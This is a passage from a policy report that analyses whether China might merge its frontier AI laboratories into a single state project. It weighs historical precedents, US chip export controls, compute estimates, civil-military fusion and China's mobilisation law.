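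Private companies still made private profits. Sinovac's sales rose from about US$0.5 billion in 2020 to more than US$19 billion in 2021, and it raised US$515 million from another drug company to expand its production. The government was relying on private drug companies while it punished other private companies by stopping Ant's listing and investigating Alibaba.

Sinopharm received the first general approval at the end of December 2020, and Sinovac and CanSino followed in February. The World Health Organization listed the Sinopharm and Sinovac vaccines for emergency use by June 2021. Both were less effective than the best Western vaccines. Sinopharm reported 79% efficacy against symptomatic illness, and a Brazilian trial of Sinovac's vaccine found about 50%, compared with around 95% for the mRNA vaccines against the early strains.

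The mobilisation very quickly produced enormous quantities of familiar kinds of vaccine, but it was slowest with mRNA, the newest technology, which China had not mastered. Regulators approved the first domestic mRNA vaccine in March 2023, after the country had abandoned its strict Covid controls. Beijing could have used the German company BioNTech's mRNA vaccine in the meantime, since the Chinese group Fosun held the local rights, but it never approved that vaccine for the general population on the mainland.

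That result can support opposite arguments about frontier AI. An official who favours central control could say that a merged mRNA project would have finished sooner. One who favours competition could answer that backing five routes guaranteed a vaccine, while a single project might have chosen the wrong route. The episode doesn't show which official is right, because China never tried a merged project.

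### Four points of comparison

The four cases differ in whether officials had a single clear target, whether the people with the necessary skills already worked for the state, whether the technology had a commercial market, and whether China had lost a foreign supply it depended on. These differences would affect any plan to centralise frontier AI.

| Case | One clear target? | Expertise in state hands? | Commercial market? | Foreign supply ended? |
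|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Yes, a test by 1964 | Yes | No | Yes, in 1959–60 |
| 863 Programme | No, seven fields | Yes, almost entirely | Small at first | No |
| Weapons after 1999 | No, many weapons | Yes | No | Only in part |
| Covid-19 vaccines | Yes | Mixed | Yes, at home and abroad | No |
| Frontier AI in 2026 | Not for AGI | Mostly private | Yes, and large | Restricted, not ended |

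The bomb is the only case where all four conditions favoured central command, and the only one where China adopted it. This is consistent with the conditions mattering, but makes it impossible to say which mattered most.

The other cases offer a little evidence about what leads China to centralise a technology. After 1999 the state owned the arms industry and was its main customer, yet it divided the industry instead of uniting it, so state ownership and the lack of a market were not enough to bring about centralisation. In 2020 officials had an emergency and a clear goal but still ran several efforts side by side, so a clear goal was not enough either.

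Losing a foreign supplier looks more important, with two qualifications. First, China had put nuclear work under one ministry in 1956, when Soviet help was still growing, so the Soviet withdrawal cannot explain that step. After the withdrawal, China narrowed the programme, forced the transfers and then created the committee. Second, a partial loss can produce a much smaller response. Western governments had embargoed arms sales to China since 1989, but Russia kept selling it fighters and warships. When Israel cancelled the sale of an airborne radar system in 2000 under American pressure, China built its own radar aircraft and left the rest of the industry as it was.

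#### Is there a clear target in AI?

AGI is currently a poor target for a command project. The atomic bomb project had a clear test of success, the detonation at Lop Nor, and Zhou's committee could divide the work into uranium mining, enrichment, detonators and a test tower, with a deadline for each. Chinese documents use the term "AGI" loosely, and researchers disagree about what would qualify and how to reach it, so nobody can yet draw up a similar list with much confidence.

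The old method would better suit a narrower goal, such as a model that finds software vulnerabilities as well as Anthropic's Mythos does. Officials could specify and test such a model, and they would know it was possible because an American company had built one. China's bomb-builders likewise knew in 1955 that an atomic bomb was possible because other countries had built them. The leaders could organise a joint project to build the model and leave the rest of the laboratories' work alone.

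#### Who has the expertise, and who pays?

The largest difference from the 1960s is that the skilled people now work for private companies. Under the 1961 order, the party could move specified categories of staff within three months because it managed all their careers. The Chinese government has its own AI institutes, including the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, but the strongest models come from companies. Travel controls can keep these companies' researchers in China but cannot make them do good work for another employer.

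Unlike the nuclear physicists, AI researchers can leave for a less sensitive job in the same city, and officials might never know how good the departing engineers were. Patriotism, isolation and a lack of other employers all helped keep the physicists in their programme. A new project could count on patriotism during a war, but at other times it would have to pay well.

Central command would also be more expensive for AI because the companies serve a large commercial market. A ministry that stopped work on nuclear medicine in 1961 affected few customers. If Alibaba and ByteDance handed over their best engineers and chips, services with hundreds of millions of users would suffer, and the companies would lose revenue that pays for research. The government would have to replace that money or accept a smaller research effort.

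The vaccine programme is the closest precedent on both points. Officials offered companies fast approval, facilities and a guaranteed buyer, and let them keep their owners and profits. The AI equivalent would be priority access to computing power, large government contracts and quick registration for companies that worked on an official goal. Laboratories could stay private under this approach, and the state could still strongly influence what they built.

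Vaccines are an imperfect comparison for AI. China could pursue five vaccine routes at once because each cost little compared with keeping the economy closed. Training a frontier model ties up thousands of advanced chips for weeks or months, so companies training at the same time need separate chips. The nuclear ministry also wanted two routes to bomb material, but when resources ran short it suspended construction on one and continued only research on it. The number of parallel AI efforts Beijing would tolerate probably depends on how scarce chips become.

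#### The limits of four cases

Four hand-picked cases cannot show how likely a security crisis is to make China centralise a technology. They leave out shocks that changed little, which a fair test would have to include. They also leave out the state's chip programme, which may be a better guide than any of the four because it combines a fairly clear goal with a partial loss of foreign supply.

Official history also favours successes. China began an anti-missile programme in the 1960s and gave it up in 1980. It started selecting astronauts for a crewed spacecraft around 1970 and cancelled the project within a few years. Top leaders backed both projects, but both get far less attention in the speeches than the bomb does. An official who knows only the celebrated cases may overrate what central command can do and be more willing to try it.

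The cases also come from different political systems. Mao's China had no private technology companies, while the leaders of 1986 and 1999 were trying to loosen the planned economy. Xi has moved power back towards the party, and the Central Science and Technology Commission, set up in 2023, could take on the role of Zhou's committee. He could therefore centralise faster than his predecessors in 1986 or 1999, but he would have to do it in a private industry, which none of them had tried.

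## Would a sudden loss of American chips lead to a single project?

China's atomic bomb project suggests that losing a foreign supplier can push Beijing towards central command. China's AI laboratories depend on American chips more than on any other foreign supply, and Washington has been cutting that supply since 2022. The argument that a sharper cut would lead to a single project is that compute would become scarce and the state would ration it. The state would give most of the chips to a few laboratories, and the rest would have to join them or stop training.

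A partial test of this argument began in November 2026, when the United States made it much harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad. Within two weeks, one of the seven laboratories, Z.ai, was reportedly behind schedule with its next flagship model.

### American controls since 2022

The first controls, in October 2022, covered advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, then designed weaker versions that stayed just within the limits, and Washington responded by tightening them.

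| Date | American measure | What Nvidia could still sell to China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Ban on the most advanced AI chips | The A800 and H800, with slower links between chips |
| October 2023 | Ban extended to the A800 and H800 | The H20, with about 15% of the H200's arithmetic power |
| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | Almost nothing |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | The H20, until Beijing restricted imports |
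| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | The H200, under conditions |
| November 2026 | Licence required for renting large amounts of compute abroad to Chinese companies | The H200 on paper, but Nvidia has stopped shipping it |

The November rule restricts Chinese companies' use of chips outside China. These companies had got round the export ban by renting computing power in foreign data centres, mostly in South-East Asia. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre anywhere in the world now needs an American licence to give a company based in China more than a set amount of computing power, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Operators that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

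The rule may not last in its present form. The law firm WilmerHale's note *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department used to advise that its export rules did not cover selling computing power as a service, and had wanted Congress to extend its authority. The department also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the rule, which the firm takes as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

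### What China can get in late 2026

American companies are still officially allowed to sell China the H200 and similar chips. The terms include independent testing in the United States, a 25% tariff and a cap of half the volume that goes to American customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia sold China US$2.4 billion of chips from this generation in the quarter to late October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them, but did not explain why. Washington never approved sales of the newer Blackwell chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

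ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in spring 2026, gives the best public count of the chips Chinese companies already had. It counts in H100-equivalents, so a chip half as fast as an H100 counts as half.

| Source of chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
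| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |

The total, about 2.8 million, is roughly an eighth of the world's AI compute. The rented figure is the least certain. ChinaTalk puts it at more than a third of the total, but an analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* puts it at roughly 30%, and Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* cites an estimate of nearly a quarter.

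Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mostly because the share of smuggling that authorities and journalists detect is unknown. Smuggled chips are expensive. In three cases that Epoch AI lists, buyers paid about US$48,000 to US$52,000 for each H100-class chip. The manufacturer's price is known in two of these cases, and was US$25,000 in one and US$37,500 in the other. These deals predate the November rule, which probably pushed prices up by leaving Chinese companies with fewer alternatives. Nvidia also announced on 30 November that it had deployed technology to track its chips' locations.

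Chinese chipmakers can't fill the gap soon. The Institute for Progress, a think-tank, estimates that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, while the United States will make 6.89 million. It says Huawei does not plan to match Nvidia's H200 before the end of 2027. SMIC, the state-backed foundry that makes Huawei's processors, is running at 98% of capacity. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, has begun producing the fast memory that AI chips need, but only a fifth of it is usable.

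UBS, a bank, expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. That would be a great success for the self-reliance policy, but it would be a poor measure of how much compute the laboratories had, because the Chinese share also rises when imports collapse.

The controls could go further. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* lists four bills in Congress:

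- The MATCH Act would press the Netherlands, Japan and other allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment.
- The Remote Access Security Act would put controls on rented compute on a firmer legal basis.
- The Chip Security Act would require chips to carry technology that verifies their location.
- The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review sales of advanced chips to China.

Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Of these bills, the MATCH Act would matter most to Beijing because it would limit how many chips China could make for itself.

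### How scarce does compute become?

An export ban stops new chips from arriving, but the chips already in China keep working. Only the compute rented abroad can disappear all at once, so even a complete American cut-off would at first remove between a quarter and a third of China's compute. China's stock would then grow more slowly than before, while American laboratories kept adding to theirs.

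The loss affects some developers more than others. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), says Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centres, while other developers train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese chips. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that losing all overseas compute could increase the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but may now have to wait until 2027. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can hold out for longer because they have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips in China.

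Not all compute in China is scarce. In July, the technology reporter Amanda Liang described a shortage of advanced capacity while lower-grade capacity stood partly idle because of incompatible software and poor scheduling (*China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, 2026). A data-centre manager quoted by Yicai Global made the same complaint in November (*China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*, 2026).

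Beijing itself causes some of the scarcity. In early November Reuters reported that officials were withholding permission for about 600,000 H200s to enter the mainland from Hong Kong, because they wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. An H200 performs as many operations per second as an H100, so these chips would replace more than half of the rented compute that ChinaTalk estimates. The 600,000 may include orders as well as chips in warehouses, since Nvidia's US$2.4 billion of quarterly sales would cover fewer than 100,000 chips at US$25,000 to US$30,000 each.

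Even if the true number is much smaller, a government that considered frontier training an emergency would probably let the chips in. Holding them back fits the five-year plan, which gives chips a higher priority than AI models. The real test will come when the loss of overseas data centres leaves the laboratories short of computing power. If officials release the chips then, they will have chosen to relieve the shortage rather than use it as a reason to take charge of the laboratories.

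### Who would hand out the chips?

Prices and waiting lists are already rationing scarce chips, so the government doesn't need to. DeepSeek and other buyers face waits of more than a year for SMIC's latest chips, and a Huawei system that rivals Nvidia's on some measures costs US$8 million, which smaller laboratories can't afford. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank quoted by The Straits Times, expects fierce competition for domestic compute in which Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba do best and start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax have to rent from their rivals.

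The state does ration one important chip, though. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that China let in the first H200s in August 2026, under import licences that officials granted case by case. Each company had American permission for up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. Several large internet companies have since received about 10,000 each. This comes close to state allocation of compute, the third rung of state control, but it applies only to imports. Officials don't seem to be telling companies how to use the chips they already have, or telling Huawei which customers to serve first.

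Officials rationed imported chips to protect demand for Chinese chips, not in response to scarcity. They gave large companies similar amounts instead of concentrating the chips in one laboratory.

#### The national computing network

The state has also built a tool for sharing compute, according to MERICS's *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*. The planning agency launched the National Integrated Computing Power Network in 2021 to link data centres across the country. One of its main parts is the China Computing Net, or C2NET, led by Peng Cheng Laboratory, which Guangdong province and the city of Shenzhen set up in 2018. The laboratory works with Huawei to connect AI computing centres and supercomputers, combine different kinds of chips and sell the capacity like a public utility. Its director, Gao Wen, compares the service to electricity, which customers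 pay for without needing to know where it comes from.

MERICS considers the network partly a response to American controls, but the network began a year before the October 2022 controls. It also does not concentrate chips on one goal, as a single project would, because it is a utility that serves whoever pays. Peng Cheng has trained its own models and helped Huawei train its PanGu models, but the strongest Chinese models come from companies that use their own or rented chips.

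Some Chinese experts want the state to go further. Zhang Yunquan, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a delegate to China's top political advisory body, complained that competition among a hundred models had scattered compute and delayed a "sovereign-level" model. He asked the state to coordinate resources and form teams like those that built China's nuclear bomb and first satellite. This is almost exactly the argument that scarce chips should lead to a single project. It has been public since 2024, but the government has not acted on it in the two years since, despite several rounds of American controls.

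One reason may be that sharing compute is difficult in practice. Officials wanted the network running by 2025, but in 2026 experts were still describing the mismatches it was supposed to fix. Different Chinese chips also need different software. Chen (2026), in *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands*, a state-media article, praised more than ten chipmakers for adapting a new SenseTime model to their chips on the day of its release. But this only let each company's chips run the finished model. Training one model on several makes of chip at once is much harder.

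#### The chip programme

Beijing's most forceful response to the loss of American chips has been to make its own. In May 2024 it set up the third phase of the national chip fund with 344 billion yuan (about US$47.5 billion), slightly more than the first two phases combined. The finance ministry and the large state banks were among the main contributors.

Much of the work centres on Huawei, a private company. In 2023 the American chip industry's trade association warned that Huawei was building a hidden network of chip plants with about US$30 billion in state support, according to Bloomberg. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret project in Shenzhen had built a prototype machine for extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method for printing the finest circuits on chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells such machines, and it is barred from selling them to China. Reuters reported that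 Huawei coordinates companies and state institutes with thousands of engineers. The prototype had not yet made a working chip. The official target for that was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

Like the bomb project, the lithography project has a clear technical goal, follows the loss of a foreign supply and has no commercial market that would pay for it. It also reportedly falls under Ding Xuexiang, who directs the Central Science and Technology Commission. If a sudden loss of American chips frightened the leaders, they would most likely expand this project first. The laboratories would be its customers, and officials might order them to use Chinese chips, but expanding the project would give officials no reason to merge them.

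### Would the winners absorb the losers?

If officials decided which laboratories got chips, those left out would not necessarily join the ones that were supplied. They could train smaller models, rent time on older chips, improve existing models or move into applications. Officials might also spread chips around to keep several laboratories going, as they did with Covid vaccine developers.

Financial pressure is the most likely way for a chip shortage to cause consolidation. Smaller laboratories such as Moonshot and Z.ai are unprofitable and have to keep releasing new models to raise money. A start-up that falls a year behind might sell itself to Alibaba or Tencent, which have chips and already own stakes in some of their smaller rivals. China could then go from seven frontier laboratories to three or four without any official ordering a merger. Regulators would have to approve such deals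 and might encourage them, but the result would be a few large private competitors rather than a state project.

The large groups are also choosing different chips. The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says all three are redirecting part of their 2027 spending. Alibaba plans to buy more from T-Head, its own chip unit. ByteDance will spend more on chips of its own design while still buying from Huawei and Cambricon. Tencent may buy more from Enflame, a chipmaker it backs, though Huawei should remain its largest Chinese supplier. Each group is building its software around a different mix of chips, which will make it harder to merge their computing centres later.

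Beijing first responded to the November rule with diplomacy. Days after Washington announced it, Xi received Trump in Shenzhen with unusual warmth, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, though the commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures. Officials seem to have hoped that talks would prevent further controls. The rule was only a few weeks old by early December 2026, so the lack of any move towards a merger means little yet.

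### What happened after October 2022

The controls of October 2022 are better evidence, because there has been time to see what followed. Singer and Sheehan write that in late 2022 the controls seemed to pose a major, perhaps existential, risk to Chinese AI. The damage later proved modest, because companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia had designed new ones that met the rules, but nobody knew that at the time. China's leaders therefore had reason to fear the shock that is supposed to lead to a single project. They responded by relaxing draft rules on generative AI and putting more money into chips, but did not take over the laboratories.

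A private company, DeepSeek, then made efficient use of the chips it had. Its parent, High-Flyer, had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the controls. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. Officials could conclude from R1 that scarcity had made a small private team more efficient, without anyone having to pool resources.

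Another shock could hurt more than the one in 2022. Companies then had months to stock up and a legal substitute to buy, and they later rented from data centres abroad. Washington has since closed or narrowed each of these ways round the controls. Models have also grown. A cluster of 2,048 chips was enough for a leading model in 2024, but no laboratory is likely to reach the frontier with so few in 2027, and a small laboratory's clever engineering might not make up for the shortage.

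### One training run, alone and pooled

Whether pooling is worthwhile depends on how much larger a training run it would allow. No reliable chip count exists for any single Chinese laboratory, so the following example rests on assumptions:

- The laboratories lose all access to data centres abroad, which leaves the 1.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counts inside China.
- The seven frontier laboratories own half of these, or 900,000. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have 240,000 each, and DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax have 45,000 each.
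- In normal times a laboratory uses half its chips to serve customers, 30% for experiments and 20% for its largest training run.
- An H100 can perform 10^15 operations per second in the number format that most training uses. A laboratory training on its own chips achieves 35% of that speed. A pooled run, with several makes of chip in several places, achieves 20%.

In 100 days (8.64 million seconds), a chip working at 35% of full speed would perform 0.35 × 10^15 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^21 operations. At 20%, it would perform about 1.7 × 10^21.

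| Who trains | Chips in the run | Operations in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| One start-up, with 20% of its chips | 9,000 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| One large group, with 20% of its chips | 48,000 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| One large group, with half its chips | 120,000 | 3.6 × 10^26 |
| All seven, with 20% of their chips | 180,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| All seven, with half their chips | 450,000 | 7.8 × 10^26 |

The start-up's figure is close to that of the largest known Chinese training runs, about 2 × 10^25. The large group's figure is probably too high, since no released Chinese model is thought to have reached 10^26. Large groups may have fewer chips suitable for training than the example assumes. Nearly half of the compute that China bought legally is H20s, which are better at running models than at training them. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found in 2025 that Huawei's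 chips were scattered among many developers and often defective. The totals could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

Joining a pool would make the largest run available to a start-up more than ten times bigger, but it would make much less difference to a large group. One large group that set aside half its chips could complete a slightly larger run than all seven laboratories contributing a fifth each, because it would lose less of its chips' speed. If all seven contributed half, their run would be only about twice as large as the single group's.

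The result depends heavily on the pool's efficiency. If it also achieved 35% of full speed, perhaps because every laboratory contributed the same kind of chip from one site, the largest run would reach 1.4 × 10^27 operations, nearly four times what the single group could do. But that would require hundreds of thousands of matching chips in one place, and China's chips are mixed and scattered after years of smuggling, stockpiling and buying from different Chinese suppliers. Outside estimates put the training of Grok 4, an American model from 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, so the pool could match or exceed that run but might still lag behind the American runs of 2027.

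### What pooling would cost

In the largest pooled run, the seven laboratories would contribute half their chips instead of the usual 20%. If they took the extra 30% entirely from experiments, they would stop testing new ideas for more than three months. Laboratories use small experiments to find out which designs and training data work before a large run, so a pool that skipped them would be using its chips on an untested design. By outside estimates, most of the computing power OpenAI used for research in 2024 went into experiments rather than final training runs.

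If the laboratories took the chips from services instead, they would have to cut the compute for Doubao, Qwen and the other services by 60%. Users would get slower answers or tighter limits, and businesses would lose some of the AI tools that Beijing has been urging them to adopt. Officials could reduce the disruption by moving services onto the older chips that are now partly idle. The national computing network was built for this kind of task. Companies would have to adapt their software first, and some models would run badly.

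Pooling would also mean fewer attempts. In the same 100 days, the 450,000 chips in the largest pooled run could instead complete fifty runs of the size a start-up can manage. Most of those runs would produce nothing new, but a few might find a cheaper method, as DeepSeek did. A single run would depend on one design, and if it failed, the laboratories would lose three months and much of a year's research. Failure is a real risk with Chinese chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend processors and had gone back to Nvidia's.

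Beijing could get much of the benefit with smaller losses by favouring one or two laboratories. Officials could let them import more of the H200s, have Huawei and SMIC serve them first and rent them capacity in state data centres. The other laboratories would keep their staff and most of their chips. That would give the state control over who could train the largest models, the third rung of the ladder, while leaving the companies separate. A shortage of chips gives officials a good reason to go that far, but they would create a single project only if they wanted one particular model badly enough to accept the losses everywhere else.

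## Would a military conflict turn civil-military fusion into a single project?

War is the most obvious thing that could make China's leaders want one model badly enough to accept such losses. American officials often cite China's policy of drawing civilian technology into the armed forces, called civil-military fusion, as proof that Chinese technology companies serve the military. So far the policy has mostly increased the number of companies competing for military contracts. A single project would reduce that number by putting the strongest laboratories under one command and leaving the others out.

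### How civil-military fusion works

In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods as well, to help the economy and make the firms more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced the term civil-military fusion (军民融合) in 2007. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy, and under him technology is meant to flow mainly the other way, from civilian companies and universities to the People's Liberation Army (PLA). *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study for Georgetown's CSET, describes the aim as an "integrated national strategic system". In January 2017 the party set up a central commission, chaired by Xi, to run the policy.

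Officials have four main ways of putting it into practice:

- The armed forces and ministries share laboratories with civilian universities. Tsinghua University set one up for advanced defence technology in 2017.
- Since 2015 the PLA has published some of its needs on a procurement website, where private companies can bid.
- Standards bodies align military and civilian technical standards, so that a part made for the civilian market also fits a military system.
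- Regulators license private suppliers. A company may need a weapons-production licence, a secrecy clearance and a certified quality system, though since 2017 regulators have merged some of the checks.

McFaul and colleagues note that a company that passes these checks and becomes a successful supplier may later receive subsidies, prestige and invitations to bid for contracts the PLA does not advertise, which often have better margins than civilian work.

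Private companies have still found the defence market hard to enter. The large state arms groups have long-standing relationships with the buyers and get preferential treatment, and a young company may wait a long time for its secrecy clearance. Corruption is another obstacle. In July 2023 the PLA department that buys weapons asked the public to report corrupt tenders going back to 2017, and that October Li Shangfu, a former head of the department, lost his post as defence minister. Companies with customers abroad also risk American sanctions if they are seen to supply the PLA.

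Chinese officials now use the term "civil-military fusion" less often in public. McFaul and colleagues say the reasons are unclear but the goals have not changed. One likely reason is that US policy made the term a liability. In 2020 the United States began refusing visas to Chinese graduate students with links to civil-military fusion, and companies that advertised their participation risked being blacklisted. Bureaucratic change may also have contributed, since the Central Science and Technology Commission took over coordinating military and civilian technology in 2023.

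### Who wins military AI contracts?

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded between January 2023 and December 2024. They looked closely at the 338 winners, out of 1,560, that had won at least two contracts. Of these, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership.

| Type of winner | Contracts | Share of contracts | Stated value | Share of stated value |
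|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies reporting no state ownership | 764 | 48% | US$101 million | 26% |
| State-owned companies | About 410 | 26% | US$243 million | 63% |
| Universities and research institutes | 423 | 26% | US$43 million | 11% |

The number for state-owned companies is an estimate based on their average contract value and the share of their notices that gave no value. Private companies won nearly half the contracts but only about a quarter of the money, because the average contract won by a state-owned company was worth more than four times as much. Some companies in the first row probably have state ties that they don't report.

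Civilian universities also do military AI work. OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* reports that Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 14 public military contracts for AI-related systems in two years, including one for a "kill web" at sea, a network that links sensors to weapons.

The dataset leaves out classified contracts, which are presumably the most important ones, and covers only a small fraction of the PLA's published purchases. The contracts it includes went to many small suppliers. The notices that state a value total US$535.5 million over two years, while DeepSeek raised almost 14 times as much from investors in June 2026 alone. The private company with the most contracts was iFlytek Digital, a speech-recognition specialist with 20. A frontier laboratory would have little commercial reason to seek this work, especially at the risk of losing foreign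 customers.

### Use of a model and work by its maker

Military units do want the laboratories' models. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, published in April 2026, describe several requests that name DeepSeek:

- In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber range, a practice network for hackers, that would work with DeepSeek on "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".
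- In May 2025 a PLA laboratory wanted 16 Nvidia H100 chips for research with DeepSeek and Qwen models.
- In August 2025 a unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate texts, analyse flight paths and compare images.
- Other units wanted DeepSeek to help command groups of unmanned vehicles and to support propaganda and "psychological attack".

Counts of such requests vary with the sample. A Reuters review, carried by The Jerusalem Post in October 2025, found a dozen military tenders that year that referred to DeepSeek and only one that named Qwen. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, counted dozens over six months on a procurement site that posts about 25,000 notices a day. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports a congressional finding that the PLA also sought other models. In October 2024 it wanted Z.ai's GLM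 models on an office network, and in January 2026 it wanted servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen.

None of this shows that the laboratories took part. Luong (2026) found in *Two Loops* that most Chinese laboratories publish their code and weights, so a military unit can download a model, train it further on its own data and run it on a closed network without telling the company. The company's safeguards would not stop the unit. In a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) estimated that anyone could remove the safeguards from Z.ai's newest open model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

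Chinese military researchers use American models too. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), Reuters reviewed more than 80 papers and patents and found that researchers had trained systems on the outputs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. This does not show that OpenAI is helping the PLA. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, judged it very likely that the PLA and the arms industry had adapted both foreign and Chinese models for intelligence work.

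The companies that adapt DeepSeek's models for the PLA are mostly other private firms. Cheung and Lau found that such firms, rather than state-owned ones, won most of the contracts for DeepSeek-based tools. One of the biggest winners was Shanxi 100 Trust, which sells servers built around Huawei processors. The makers of the models are therefore only indirectly involved in these deals. They may answer an integrator's technical questions, as any software company might, or may not know about the deal.

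#### The American claims

American officials say DeepSeek does more than that. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters anonymously that the company had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations in ways that went "above and beyond open-source access". NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, which carried the interview, adds that DeepSeek had reportedly provided technology services to PLA research institutions and appeared more than 150 times in PLA and defence industry procurement records. Reuters could not verify the records. In October a State Department spokesperson repeated the main charge on the record.

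If the official was right about the services, DeepSeek has done military work itself. But the 150 mentions don't prove it, because a notice that names a freely available model counts as a mention. Washington has published no contract, payment or message between DeepSeek and the PLA. It may hold intelligence that it cannot release, but it also had a reason to make the charge, because it was trying to limit DeepSeek's access to American chips.

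The US Commerce Department put Z.ai on a trade blacklist in January 2025 for advancing China's military modernisation, a charge the company denied. In November 2026 the two House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber-intelligence unit had visited Z.ai's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and the company. They did not say what the visitors discussed, and IANS notes that they identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. A cyber unit might want help with hacking, or it might want a warning, for defence, about flaws that Z.ai's model had found in Chinese systems.

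The Cairo Review article contradicts these claims, stating that "there is no evidence" that Chinese AI laboratories have been deeply involved in the military-industrial complex, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic. It came out in June 2026, before the House report but a year after the State Department's charge, so "no evidence" is too strong. There are official allegations and some suggestive contacts, but no public document shows a frontier laboratory training a model to a military order. Anthropic, by comparison, has openly placed engineers inside the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service.

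Some Chinese military researchers also describe a gap between the PLA and the AI industry. Segye Ilbo's *중 연구진 “중국 군사용 AI, 외국에 비해 성능 크게 떨어져”*, a Korean report of September 2026, summarises a paper by researchers from the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force under the same command as the PLA. They wrote that military models still lagged well behind foreign ones and mostly answered questions or drafted text. They also said the services had too few AI specialists, and that those hired from industry knew too little about military matters. They proposed sending soldiers to civilian universities and bringing civilian experts into exercises and daily combat readiness, which suggests that the AI laboratories were not already deeply involved.

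### What the mobilisation law allows

The National Defence Mobilisation Law, in force since July 2010, lets the state take over civilian property and assign civilians to support the armed forces, so in a war the PLA would not have to rely on downloads and tenders. Beijing is not known to have ordered a mobilisation under the law.

The legislature's standing committee decides whether to mobilise all or part of the country, and the president issues the order. China need not be at war, but its sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity or security must be under threat. "Unity" plainly covers Taiwan. If the threat is direct and cannot wait, the State Council and the Central Military Commission may act before the standing committee decides, reporting to it at the same time. A 2020 revision of the separate National Defence Law added threats to China's "development interests" as a ground for mobilisation.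 A severe technology embargo might qualify under that wording, although this is untested.

| What the state might want from a laboratory | What the 2010 law provides |
|---|---|
| Data centres, servers and chips | Requisition, if state reserves cannot meet the need in time. The government must give a receipt, return the property after use and compensate for damage |
| Engineers | "Defence service" for men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55, with some exemptions. The employer goes on paying them |
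| A change in what the company makes | Orders for companies with mobilisation duties to switch to military production or expand it, with compensation for direct losses |
| Control of a chatbot or network | Special controls on information networks, telecoms and the media in the mobilised area |
| Model weights | No clear provision |

All organisations and individuals must accept requisition, so private ownership does not protect a laboratory. The law exempts a household's home and everyday goods, and places such as nurseries and care homes. The last row of the table is uncertain because the law allows requisition of civilian facilities, equipment, premises and other materials. Chips fit that definition, but a file of model weights is harder to class as a material, and "returning" a copy means little. Officials could get round this by using the security laws that already oblige companies to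 assist in peacetime, or by taking the servers with the weights still on them.

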